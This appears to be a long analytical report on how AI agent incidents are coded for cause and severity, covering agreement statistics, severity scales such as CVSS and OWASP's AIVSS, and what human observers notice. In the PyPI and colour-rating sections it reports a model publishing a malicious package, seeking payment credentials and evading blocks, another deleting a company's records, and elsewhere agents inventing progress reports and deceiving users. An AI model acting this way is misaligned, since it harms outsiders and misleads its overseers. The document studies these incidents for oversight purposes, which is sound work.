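The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed another measure, AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two categories, the agreement expected by chance is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of cases that the raters flag. Here q is 0.01 and expected agreement is 0.0198, so AC1 is about 0.99. Gwet reasons that raters guess only on difficult cases, so their agreement on hundreds of easy ones should not be attributed to chance.

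The next table compares this example with two others that also have 99 per cent agreement on 1,000 transcripts.

| Measure | Each flags 10, with 5 in common | A flags 10, B flags none | Each flags 500, with 495 in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Agreement on positives | 50% | 0% | 99% |
| AC1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Rater B's results in the middle column could have come from a monitor that was switched off, yet AC1 is still 0.99. AC1's supporters rightly point out that kappa can look poor when two raters disagree on only ten cases in a thousand. But in incident records those few cases are the ones that matter, and AC1 can be high even when the raters disagree on all of them.

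Kappa is also unstable when incidents are rare. If rater B changed one of the five shared flags to a pass, percent agreement would fall only from 99 to 98.9 per cent, but kappa would drop from 0.49 to 0.42.

A study should therefore publish all four counts from the first table, because readers can calculate every other measure from them. If there are more than two categories, it should publish a full table showing which codes the coders confused with each other. If it gives summary figures, it should report percent agreement, kappa with a confidence interval, and agreement on positives. It should also explain how the researchers chose the cases, because picking equal numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts will probably produce a higher kappa than picking at random, even if the coders are no better.

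### Several coders and missing codes

Kappa in its basic form compares two coders who have both coded every case. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Researchers calculate the expected disagreement by pooling every coder's codes and working out how often two codes drawn at random would differ. In the first transcript example, the raters disagree on 1 per cent of cases and random pairs would differ about 1.98 per cent of the time, so alpha is about 0.495, almost the same as kappa.

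Alpha compares the codes within each case in pairs, so it works with any number of coders and when some codes are missing. If three analysts code the cause of the chair order as "system", "system" and "contextual", there are three pairs, one of which matches. If the third analyst had not coded the case, the other two codes would still form a pair. A case is excluded only if fewer than two people coded it. Like a weighted form of kappa, alpha can also take account of the order of codes such as severity levels.

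Rare categories have this effect in real data too. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. When coders looked for texts about commercial issues, pairs of them agreed on 90 per cent of the texts on average, but alpha was only 0.37. For fiscal policy, they agreed on 88 per cent, but alpha was 0.73. Few texts were about commercial issues, so in most cases where coders agreed, they agreed that a text was about something else.

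### Why the customary thresholds are conventions

Researchers often translate these scores into words. On a popular scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Krippendorff recommends an alpha above 0.80 for firm conclusions and allows tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80.

Two recent studies describe nearly identical scores differently. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 public reports of AI incidents involving children and called an alpha of 0.67 "only moderate". De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) treated a kappa of 0.66 as substantial in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*. Neither description is wrong, because the formulas for alpha and kappa don't set a boundary between moderate and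 substantial agreement.

How much agreement is enough depends on how the codes will be used. An alpha of 0.67 may be enough to show that one cause is five times as common as another, since a moderate number of miscoded cases would not reverse the order. It would be a poor basis for claiming that a category grew by 10 per cent in a year, or for fining a company over a single code. A fixed threshold also does not account for how common the incidents are, and in the transcript examples that alone moved kappa from 0.49 to 0.98.

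### What studies of incident coding have found

None of the available studies focuses on agents, so they are indirect evidence of how reliably people would code agent incidents. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) sorted serious failures in Microsoft's systems for running language models into four causes. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) asked raters whether database entries matched a precise question, such as how many incidents of injury or property damage involve self-driving cars. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) divided failures such as legal filings with invented citations into six classes. The table shows how closely people agreed.

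| Study | Cases compared | Coders | Judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | 150 of 1,331 | Two people | Kind of harm | Alpha 0.73 |
| | | | Failure mode (how the system failed) | Alpha 0.67 |
| | | | Worst-case flag | Kappa 0.58 |
| de Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | 100 of 1,256 | Two researchers | Whether the incident happened at work | Kappa 0.79 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Sample of database entries | Three people | Match with a question about self-driving cars | Mean kappa 0.56 |
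| | Sample of database entries | Four people | Match with a question about chatbots | Mean kappa 0.68 |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 31 of 156 | Original and repeat coders | One of four causes | Kappa 0.89 |
| Bajaj | 20 | The author and one engineer | One of six classes | Kappa 1.00 |

#### Causes are harder to code than harms

In the study of incidents involving children, coders agreed more on the kind of harm than on the failure mode, perhaps because reporters usually state who was hurt and how, while coders often have to infer what went wrong inside a company or product. The worst-case flag, which marks harm that coders could not confirm from the reports, requires even more guesswork and had the lowest agreement.

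Jiao and colleagues found that coders had most trouble separating violations of contextual norms from failures to comply with rules, and improper use from malicious use. Violation of contextual norms was the most common failure mode, with 398 incidents, against 227 for failure to comply with rules. If a second team moved 86 incidents, just over a fifth of the larger category, from the first category to the second, their order would reverse. The researchers sensibly treat every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional.

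The researchers calculated agreement on a random sample of 150 incidents before the coders discussed their differences. This is the right time to measure it, because coders who talk until they reach consensus always end up agreeing. But the paper says that two people independently coded all the incidents after a pilot, so the researchers could presumably have calculated agreement on many more than 150 and obtained more precise figures.

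#### High scores from small samples

The Microsoft study's kappa of 0.89 is based on 31 incidents and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.00. If those incidents were spread across the four causes roughly as in the full set, 29 matches out of 31 would give a kappa of 0.89 and 28 would give about 0.83, so one engineer's decision about one incident could change the score by about 0.06. The high score is still believable because the categories are few and technical, the coders could consult internal records, and they had already tested and revised their rules.

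The perfect score is weaker evidence, because two coders who agreed on only 86 per cent of cases in the long run would still match on 20 out of 20 about one time in 20. Bajaj discloses that the second coder, an engineer at Meta, also wrote a paper that the study cites. The connection is modest, but two people who work on the same problem may share assumptions that a newcomer wouldn't. For example, both coders classified invented legal advice and citations by their legal consequences rather than by the model's error, although the engineer recognised that these cases were ambiguous.

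The descriptions may also have made the task easier. A simple keyword program reproduced Bajaj's label for 49 of the study's 50 incidents. Bajaj had developed the keywords on those same incidents, so the result is weak evidence of how well the program would label new ones. But it suggests that the descriptions contain strong clues to the intended class. Coders working from raw logs would have to find those clues themselves.

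#### When one person supplies the answer key

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks of applications that use language models. Lambros and Wilson (2026), two members of its working group, compared the list with incident records in an unofficial analysis, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. Three models assigned 6,639 incidents to one of 20 categories or to none. One reviewer, the project's author, then checked 1,200 of them, coding each from its text alone before looking at the models' votes and settling on a final code.

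The reviewer's initial code differed from the models' consensus in 75 per cent of cases, and the final code differed in 553 cases, or 46 per cent. After seeing the consensus, the reviewer therefore switched to it in a net total of roughly 350 cases. Seeing the models' votes may have helped the reviewer notice something they had missed, or may simply have swayed a hesitant judgement. Nobody can tell which because there was no second reviewer, which Lambros and Wilson acknowledge as their central limitation.

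They attribute the disagreement to ambiguous categories. A deepfake video that spreads a political lie, for instance, fits their categories for misinformation, for weaponised AI and for attacks through images or sound. Judged against the reviewer's codes, the models were right about 93 per cent of the incidents they labelled as prompt injection, but only 13 per cent of those they labelled as weaknesses in vector databases, which let a model look up text by its meaning. Both figures could change if another expert coded the incidents.

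Lambros and Wilson also used the same categories to code 46 agent incidents that another OWASP group had collected, and they reproduced only 26 per cent of the existing labels. The sample is too small to settle much, but the result is a reason not to assume that categories for language models will suit agents. They present a kappa of 0.20 as a main result, but it compares the experts' ranking of the risks with a ranking derived from incidents. It does not measure whether two coders would agree on a case.

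### Do models agree with people as well as people agree with each other?

Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 language models the same texts and written instructions as three human coders. On the seven tasks where the human coders agreed more, alpha among them averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven tasks, alpha among the human coders averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. In this experiment, recent models agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. The 165 online crowd workers agreed with the human coders less than the models did.

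Models also tended to disagree with human coders on the same texts that the coders disagreed about among themselves. On the easier tasks, the models matched a given coder about 89 per cent of the time when the other two coders agreed, but only 66 per cent when those two differed. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from ambiguous texts or instructions rather than a weakness specific to models.

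The evidence from incident reports supports the same conclusion but is much more limited. In the study by Mengesha and colleagues, a model's mean kappa with human raters was 0.69 on the self-driving question, compared with 0.56 among the human raters. On the chatbot question, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. The researchers call this a sanity check with negligible statistical power, since each question had only three or four human raters and they ran only one model, once. One rater matched the model perfectly on the chatbot question, and the researchers suspect that the rater may have seen the model's answers.

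The overall score also hid a weakness in how the model judged whether a report described the right kind of event for the self-driving question. On that judgment alone, people agreed with each other at 0.80, but the model agreed with them at only 0.51.

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the 100 reports that their two researchers had coded. Kappa between the model's codes and those the researchers had agreed on together was 0.66 at first. The team studied the model's errors, revised the prompt and ran it on the same reports, and kappa rose to 0.85. That exceeds the 0.79 between the two researchers, but the comparison favors the model, because the revised prompt may partly fit the quirks of those reports and an agreed code is probably easier to match than one person's first attempt. Testing the revised prompt on a second set of 100 reports would have been fairer.

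#### Why similar agreement does not show that either is right

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that researchers should not assume the human is right when a person and a model disagree. Their results support this well. They also treat similar agreement as some evidence that the models' codes are valid. This is reasonable for political texts, where there may be no fact about a passage's meaning beyond how careful readers interpret it.

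Incident reports are different because there is often a fact outside the report that shows whether a code is right. If the report leaves that fact out, three people and 13 models can all agree and still be wrong, as happened with the two coders who saw only the agent's summary of the chair task.

Matching people is also a low standard when people barely agree with each other, as on the tasks where human alpha averaged 0.28. The paper's three authors did the human coding without training or practice on the tasks, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. Their findings make a good case for letting capable models do routine coding under the same written rules as people, but someone still needs to check a sample of codes against logs. That check is especially important if one model codes the whole database, because it may repeat the same misreading in hundreds of entries.

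### What raises agreement, and what it may cost

Clearer decision rules can greatly improve agreement. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, adding definitions, examples of what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. These coders had already coded the same texts under the old instructions, so familiarity may have helped, but most of the recent models improved too. Two small models did worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complex for them.

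A rule can also make coders agree on the wrong answer. When a Microsoft incident had several causes, Ranganathan and colleagues assigned it to the one that appeared first in the summary. Two coders can easily agree under that rule, but their answer depends on the order in which an engineer mentioned the causes. If the engineer mentioned a timeout before the faulty configuration that caused it, both coders would record the timeout.

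Coding every unclear case as "no" raises agreement but biases the count downwards. Nakamura and colleagues propose giving a range instead. If 20 of 100 reports clearly describe an agent exceeding its permissions and another 15 are arguable, the range is 20 to 35 per cent. This is less convenient than a single figure, but it shows readers how much the result depends on the unclear cases.

Merging two categories gives coders fewer ways to differ, so it can never lower percent agreement. It can lower kappa, however, because chance agreement also rises. Jiao and colleagues could have combined violations of contextual norms with failures to comply with rules, since they already place both in a broader family of deployment failures.

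A broad category can hide problems that need different fixes, as the two autonomous-vehicle accidents illustrated. Here it would include both Snap's chatbot, which discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and Amazon, which kept children's voice recordings after parents had asked it to delete them. A database can keep the detailed codes for investigators and publish totals only for the broader categories, with a separate agreement figure for each level.

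**Training** usually means that coders practise on a few cases, compare answers and discuss the differences. In the Microsoft study, two raters did this with about a fifth of the incidents and then revised the rulebook. It is important to write the decisions down, because if coders merely come to understand one another, their agreement will rise but a new team won't be able to reproduce their codes. Nakamura and colleagues prohibited such discussions because the models would not have had access to what the people agreed. Training can also spread the trainer's mistakes to all the coders.

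Independent double coding shows where two people's first answers differ, so that they can return to the evidence before choosing a final code, but it doesn't make those first answers more alike. Neither coder should see the other's answer or a model's vote beforehand, because the OWASP reviewer often changed position after seeing the votes. The main drawback is the time required, as every case needs two readings and some need a discussion.

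Nakamura and colleagues suggest a version that needs less human work, in which several models code every case and people concentrate on the cases where the models disagree. Models tend to disagree where people do, so this should find many of the ambiguous reports. It will miss cases where all the models make the same mistake, so people also need to check a random sample of the cases where the models agree, using the original logs where they survive.

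## Coding how severe an incident was

A severity code for the order of forty chairs could measure at least six things:

| Measure | Question about the chair order |
|---|---|
| Harm done | How much did the company lose? |
| Harm that was likely | How much do companies usually lose when an agent does this? |
| Limit crossed | Did the agent miss a hint in the request, or get around a spending block? |
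| Reversibility | Will the supplier take the chairs back? |
| Number affected | Did one company pay for unwanted chairs, or did fifty? |
| Conduct | Did the agent misread a button, or knowingly buy the chairs and hide it? |

An incident can be severe in the harm it caused but not in the agent's conduct, or the reverse. Suppose one agent misreads a form and buys chairs that the supplier won't take back, while another forges a manager's approval for the same order and the supplier cancels it for free. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most severe, a coder might give the misreading 5 for harm and 1 for conduct, and the forgery the reverse. Both incidents average 3, but the company could reasonably keep the agent that misread the form and lower its spending limit, while it should probably stop using the agent that forged the approval at once.

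Some published schemes mix these measures. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry coalition for AI security, advises responders to rank incidents by severity, "blast radius", regulatory exposure and customer impact. Regulatory exposure is a good reason to deal with an incident early, but ranking by it would place the same event higher at a hospital than at a furniture shop. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines a "deviation" as an event that causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. This definition does not cover an event that does little harm but is hard to contain.

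Other proposals record these measures separately. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) classifies scenarios by whether recovery would be extremely costly or impossible, and assigns a severity class separately. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has separate fields for whether harm occurred, how independently the agent acted, and whether the agent acted at all or was only the target. The harm field is marked true only if a real party experienced the reported consequence, so it is false for a demonstration on a live system that affected nobody.

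### An outcome scale for medication errors

Medicine has a simple scale that measures only harm done. The National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), a US body, maintains an index with nine categories, from A to I. According to NCC MERP (2022), the council adopted it to classify errors by the severity of their outcome. A decision algorithm from NCC MERP (2001) leads the coder to a category through yes-or-no questions:

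| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did an actual error occur? | If no, A |
| Did it reach the patient? | If no, B |
| Did it contribute to the patient's death? | If yes, I |
| Did the patient suffer harm? | If no, D if the patient needed extra monitoring or an intervention to prevent harm; otherwise C |
| Did the patient need an intervention to sustain life? | If yes, H |
| Was the harm permanent? | If yes, G |
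| Did the patient need a hospital stay, or a longer one? | If yes, F; if no, E |

Suppose a pharmacist supplies ten times the prescribed dose. The error is coded B if a nurse notices before giving the drug, D if the patient takes it and needs only extra monitoring, and I if the patient dies. Because the same mistake can receive any of these codes, the index is a reasonable measure of what happened to patients but a poor guide to how dangerous the pharmacy's procedures are.

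The order of the questions also contains a value judgement. An incident is coded H if the patient needs resuscitation and then recovers fully, but G if the patient permanently loses their hearing. Treating the letters as a ranking therefore means judging the resuscitation to be worse.

### A formula for software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws in software, whether or not anybody has exploited them. An analyst rates eight features of a flaw, and a formula turns the ratings into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

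Take an invented flaw in version 3.1 of the system: the supplier's website lets a visitor plant a script that runs in other customers' browsers. Four features describe how easy the attack is. The attacker can work over the internet (0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77) and no account (0.85), but a customer has to open the page (0.62). Three more describe the damage, which is a minor loss of confidentiality (0.22), a minor loss of integrity (0.22) and no loss of availability (0). The calculation is then:

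- exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84
- impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.78 × 0.78 × 1) = 2.51
- score = 2.84 + 2.51 = 5.35, which the system rounds up to 5.4

The eighth feature, scope, is whether the flaw affects anything beyond the security boundary of the faulty component. If it does, the formula adjusts the impact and multiplies the total by 1.08. Analysts could disagree about scope here, because the fault is in the website but the script runs in a customer's browser. They could also disagree about whether merely opening a page counts as "user interaction". Their choices give these scores:

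| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction required | 5.4 (medium) | 6.1 (medium) |
| No user interaction | 6.5 (medium) | 7.2 (high) |

The analysts agree on everything the flaw lets an attacker do, but a company that urgently repairs only flaws rated high or critical would treat this one as urgent in one case out of four.

### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP's AI vulnerability scoring system, AIVSS, extends CVSS to agents. Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. Like CVSS, AIVSS rates flaws rather than incidents. OWASP reasons that the same flaw is more dangerous in an agent that can act on it than in a passive program.

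An assessor starts with a score from CVSS version 4.0, then rates ten features of the agent as absent (0), partial (0.5) or full (1). The features include acting without human approval, access to powerful tools, long-term memory, and the ability to change its own code or instructions. The formula fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

- uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten ratings / 10) × threat multiplier
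- AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor runs from 1 for weak or absent safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate results. The CVSS score is only 2.1, and the ten ratings add up to 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 4.98, so the final score is 7.1, which is high. OWASP treats such a large uplift as a reason to restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because fixing the underlying flaw alone would achieve little. This useful advice comes more from the separate ratings than from the total.

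OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores, because the scores are ordinal. They rank flaws, but the step from 5 to 6 need not equal the step from 9 to 10. The warning is right, but the AIVSS formula also assumes equal steps, because it adds up ten ordinal ratings and multiplies by the result. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of AI harms, avoids the problem by ranking affected groups by the severity of potential harm and using only their order.

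The scores also bunch at the top. In OWASP's ten worked scenarios, the CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, and three are critical. After the uplift, all ten are high or critical, and seven are critical. High scores are no surprise, since the scenarios illustrate what OWASP considers the core risks. But OWASP tells users to treat scores within one band as equivalent, so the uplifted scores are less useful for deciding which flaws to fix first.

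### The PyPI package on two scales

Fifteen systems installed Claude Mythos 5's malicious PyPI package, which gave the model access to a security vendor's database. The incident shows that an outcome scale and a flaw score can differ widely.

To apply the medication index, a coder has to replace "patient" with "outside organisation". The error reached outsiders and nobody died, so the category depends on whether anybody was harmed. If harm means a lasting loss, the case is probably a D, because the owners had to check their machines and replace credentials to prevent such a loss. If unauthorised access to a database is itself harm, the case is an E. It could be a G if the model copied confidential records, since nobody can make those secret again. The index works for medicine partly because NCC MERP defines harm as impairment of the body or mind, or the resulting pain. An index for agents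 would need an equally clear definition.

OWASP's closest AIVSS example is a compromised software library that takes over any machine that loads it, which has a CVSS score of 9.3. With that score and no effective mitigation, the AIVSS score must be between 9.3 and 10, however the coder rates the agent. It is fair to treat mitigation as weak here because the evaluation ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models. The example is an imperfect match, though, because its agent is the victim of the library, whereas Mythos 5 was the author.

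| Scheme | What it measures | Code for the PyPI case |
|---|---|---|
| Medication index, adapted | Harm done | D or E, possibly G |
| OWASP's AIVSS | Harm that the flaw makes possible | 9.3 to 10, critical |
| Anthropic's colour ratings | The model's conduct | Two reds and one orange |

The AIVSS score would be the same if nobody had installed the package or if 15,000 systems had. The medication index would give a B if nobody had installed it. With 15,000 installations, the index might give the same grade as it did for the actual incident, because it grades the worst harm to a patient and doesn't count patients. Neither scale records the number affected, so the report form needs a separate field for it.

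*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) applied a proposed set of criteria to ten incidents and found a similar gap. A vulnerability in a platform for agents had a realised severity of 2 to 3, but could have reached 4 to 5 if someone had exploited it. The cases involving deepfakes and psychologically harmful conversations were severe enough to escalate only when many small harms were counted together.

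#### Anthropic's colours

Anthropic rated three of its models from red (more concerning) to green (less concerning), and called the assessment subjective. It rated three aspects of each model's behaviour, though not always the same three. Mythos 5 received red both for ignoring strong evidence that the internet was real and for disregarding whether that mattered. It received orange for weak signs that its statements did not match its internal state.

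The transcript partly supports the red codes. Mythos 5 needed an email address before it could upload anything, and it needed a phone number to register one. It tried to use credentials for payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked and published three versions of the package.

Claude Opus 4.7 received one green and two yellows, although Anthropic reports that it downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. If the company couldn't restore those records, the harm was permanent, and a scale based on outcomes would probably rate this incident as more severe than the PyPI case. Anthropic's colours rank the two models in the opposite order. Both rankings are defensible, but a single severity code can record only one of them.

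The green rating is also debatable. Anthropic gave it to Opus 4.7 because the model accepted that its target was real, while stating that the company was part of the exercise. This reasoning is more honest than Mythos 5's, but some coders would think it worse to knowingly attack a real company. Without a written rule for each colour, nobody can say which reading is correct.

### Weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, which suits categories of cause but not levels of severity. Two coders who choose "high" and "critical" for the same incident are closer than two who choose "low" and "critical". Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with the distance between the codes:

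weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty is commonly the square of the distance between the two grades, so disagreements of one, two and three levels carry penalties of 1, 4 and 9. Suppose two coders grade 40 incidents on a four-level scale, each uses every level ten times, and they disagree on eight incidents. The average penalty expected by chance is 2.5.

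| | All eight differ by one level | All eight differ by three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Example | High and critical | Low and critical |
| Penalty for each | 1 | 9 |
| Average penalty observed | 8 × 1 / 40 = 0.2 | 8 × 9 / 40 = 1.8 |
| Weighted kappa | 1 − 0.2 / 2.5 = 0.92 | 1 − 1.8 / 2.5 = 0.28 |
| Ordinary kappa | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Weighted kappa is the better summary when small disagreements matter less than large ones, but it is misleading when a decision depends on one boundary. If "critical" incidents go to a regulator and "high" ones don't, the coders with a weighted kappa of 0.92 may disagree about whether to report eight incidents. Researchers should therefore also report how often coders placed the same incident on opposite sides of each boundary that affects a decision.

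### How consistently people and models code severity

The best evidence on severity scores comes from software security. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work and had each rate four of eight flaws. On scope, about 60 per cent chose "unchanged" and 40 per cent "changed" for every flaw examined. One participant said of scope, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses". For a planted script like the one in the worked example, 58 per cent said the attack required user interaction, the answer given in the official examples.

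Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68 per cent of them changed at least one rating. They changed 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43 per cent), raising 27 and lowering 24. The near balance suggests that people were not simply becoming stricter or learning the right answer. This inconsistency also limits what a second coder can show, because some of the disagreement between two people would appear even if one person coded the case twice.

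These figures probably overstate the inconsistency of CVSS as a whole. The researchers chose features that experts found contentious, and two of the eight entries were weaknesses that an attacker can't exploit directly. CVSS 4.0 has since replaced scope with separate ratings for the faulty system and for other systems. Still, an earlier survey that Wunder and colleagues cite used flaws chosen mostly at random, and 38 per cent of its ratings differed in severity from those in the US national database.

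Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documentation while rating did better, but about 30 per cent had never read it. That guidance is spread over three documents, so a coding manual for agent incidents should probably put its rules and examples in one place, preferably on the form.

The study also includes an example of how the distance between raters' choices affects an agreement score. For a flaw in Google Chrome, raters split about 70 to 30 between "network" and "local" attack, and agreement, measured by Finn's coefficient, was 0.33. For another flaw, about 60 per cent chose "network" and nearly 30 per cent "adjacent network", and the coefficient was 0.75. Raters were divided to a similar degree on both flaws, but the second score was higher because "adjacent network" is next to "network" on the list, while "local" is two places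 away.

*Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors*, a 2007 study, tested the medication index by having users of an error-reporting database categorise 27 scenarios with the index alone, a paper algorithm or a computer version. For their analysis, the researchers merged some of the nine categories because they thought readers could interpret them as substantially similar. Merging them is sensible if the distinctions don't affect patient care, but agreement on merged categories doesn't show that hospitals can reliably separate all nine.

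The closest test for agents is in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which had three leading models read records of agents using tools and grade the severity of the agents' actions. Each model matched the study's reference codes exactly in more than 85 per cent of cases, with a weighted kappa above 0.8. Despite this agreement, all three gave level 4 to every case that belonged at level 6, so a company using them to find its most severe incidents would have found none at that level. The models identified the worst single action, such as sending data to an outsider, but missed that a later step had escalated it. They also tended to overrate severity elsewhere, partly because they mistook harmless external actions for attacks.

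No comparable figure exists for people grading the severity of agent incidents. The nearest is the kappa of 0.58 for the worst-case flag in the study of AI incidents involving children.

### What pushes a severity code up or down

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. It doesn't affect a scale that measures only outcomes, but knowing the outcome can easily sway a coder who is rating conduct or likely harm. For example, Anthropic's internal research model looked careful because it stopped its attack, but in reruns it usually continued.

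One remedy is to give the coder a transcript that stops before the consequences appear, though hiding the outcome is difficult when the incident has already been in the news. Another is to rate conduct by how often it recurs over many runs, which depends less on luck than the result of a single run. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. But the newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, so their behaviour on the real internet could differ.

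#### Developers grading themselves

A developer also has a conflict of interest when it grades the severity of its own model's incidents. Anthropic's red ratings show that a company can grade its own model harshly, but outsiders still depend on its definitions. After searching its records more widely, Anthropic reported finding no other cases "of similar or worse severity". Readers can't check that without knowing what threshold it used, and a lower threshold might have added cases.

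*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's written argument that a model was safe. The company had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as more than $1 billion of economic impact, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They drew on New York's RAISE Act, whose threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and on a British government scale, where severe harm starts at 101 deaths. An incident that killed 60 people would meet the New York threshold but not the British one.

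Having outsiders grade severity reduces the conflict of interest, and the federal practices recommend independent auditors. But an auditor who sees only the developer's summary can grade only what the developer chose to include, and auditors without a written scale may disagree about severity as much as CVSS users do.

#### Legal thresholds

Codes also become less reliable when a particular level triggers a legal duty. One participant in the CVSS study said they had arbitrarily chosen "physical" as the attack route to force a low score, apparently only because they considered the weakness minor. An engineer who knows that "critical" means a report to the state within 72 hours has a much stronger reason to choose inputs that produce a lower code, while a cautious lawyer might report everything.

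It would help if the coder recorded facts, such as 15 installations, one leaked credential used and one database entered, and somebody else decided whether those facts meet a legal definition. Regulators could also check whether a company's severity scores cluster just below the threshold. This check works for a company with thousands of scored incidents, but not for a laboratory that discloses five a year.

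Separate codes leave the reader to decide which incident was worse. Responders with three alerts and one engineer need a ranking, and they will improvise one if the form doesn't include it. An organisation can publish its rule for combining the codes, for instance that permanent harm or a forged approval always ranks first, and keep the original codes in the record so that researchers who would weigh them differently can apply their own rule.

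## What human observers catch and miss

Nobody can code the severity of an incident that nobody noticed. Five kinds of people might notice when an agent does something it shouldn't, and each sees a different part of the event. For the order of forty chairs, they compare as follows:

| Observer | What they see | Reason to report | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (the office manager) | The answer and, later, the invoice | She wants the money back | Actions with no visible result |
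| Approver (whoever clicks "allow") | A request to submit a form | Duty, though the report may expose their own mistake | Harmful requests that look routine |
| Affected outsider (the supplier) | An order from a known account | None, unless the order causes a loss | That an agent acted, and that nobody wanted it to |
| Transcript reviewer | The agent's reasoning and tool calls | Reviewing is their job | Effects outside the transcript, and runs that nobody opens |
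| Member of the public who posts a complaint | Usually what the user sees | To warn others or get advice | Dull, subtle or confidential cases |

### The user

Users know agents mainly by their results. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. The practitioners based their understanding on what they could observe and review, such as outputs and changed files, and were less sure how the agent made decisions or used data. A user will probably notice a missing file but miss the agent reading a file it didn't need.

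Most problems that users act on are ordinary. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), chosen a poor approach (54 per cent) or changed more than the developer asked (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent had stepped in because of a risky or destructive command. A developer who catches one of these problems will usually correct the agent and carry on without filing an incident report. Only 20 per cent said they log or audit their agents' actions.

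According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise, from about 5 to 9 per cent of work steps. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but users may also interrupt more because more goes wrong in sessions without individual approvals. The data don't measure how many problems users failed to interrupt.

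Users also depend on the agent's own account of its work, which may be false. In one case posted online, xAI's Grok spent months inventing ticket numbers and review deadlines for a user's suggested edits to an online encyclopedia, although it had access to no such review process. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The true share is probably higher, because successful deceptions are unlikely to be documented.

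### The person who approves actions

Many agents ask permission before they run a command or open a file, so the approver sees the exact action before it does any harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, which suggests that they may miss harmful actions even though they are well placed to catch them.

Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it, whereas Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

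The testers had none of their own code at stake, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting a real database. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automated check the default. In a post on the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation requests tire people out, but he wants more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about prompt injection.

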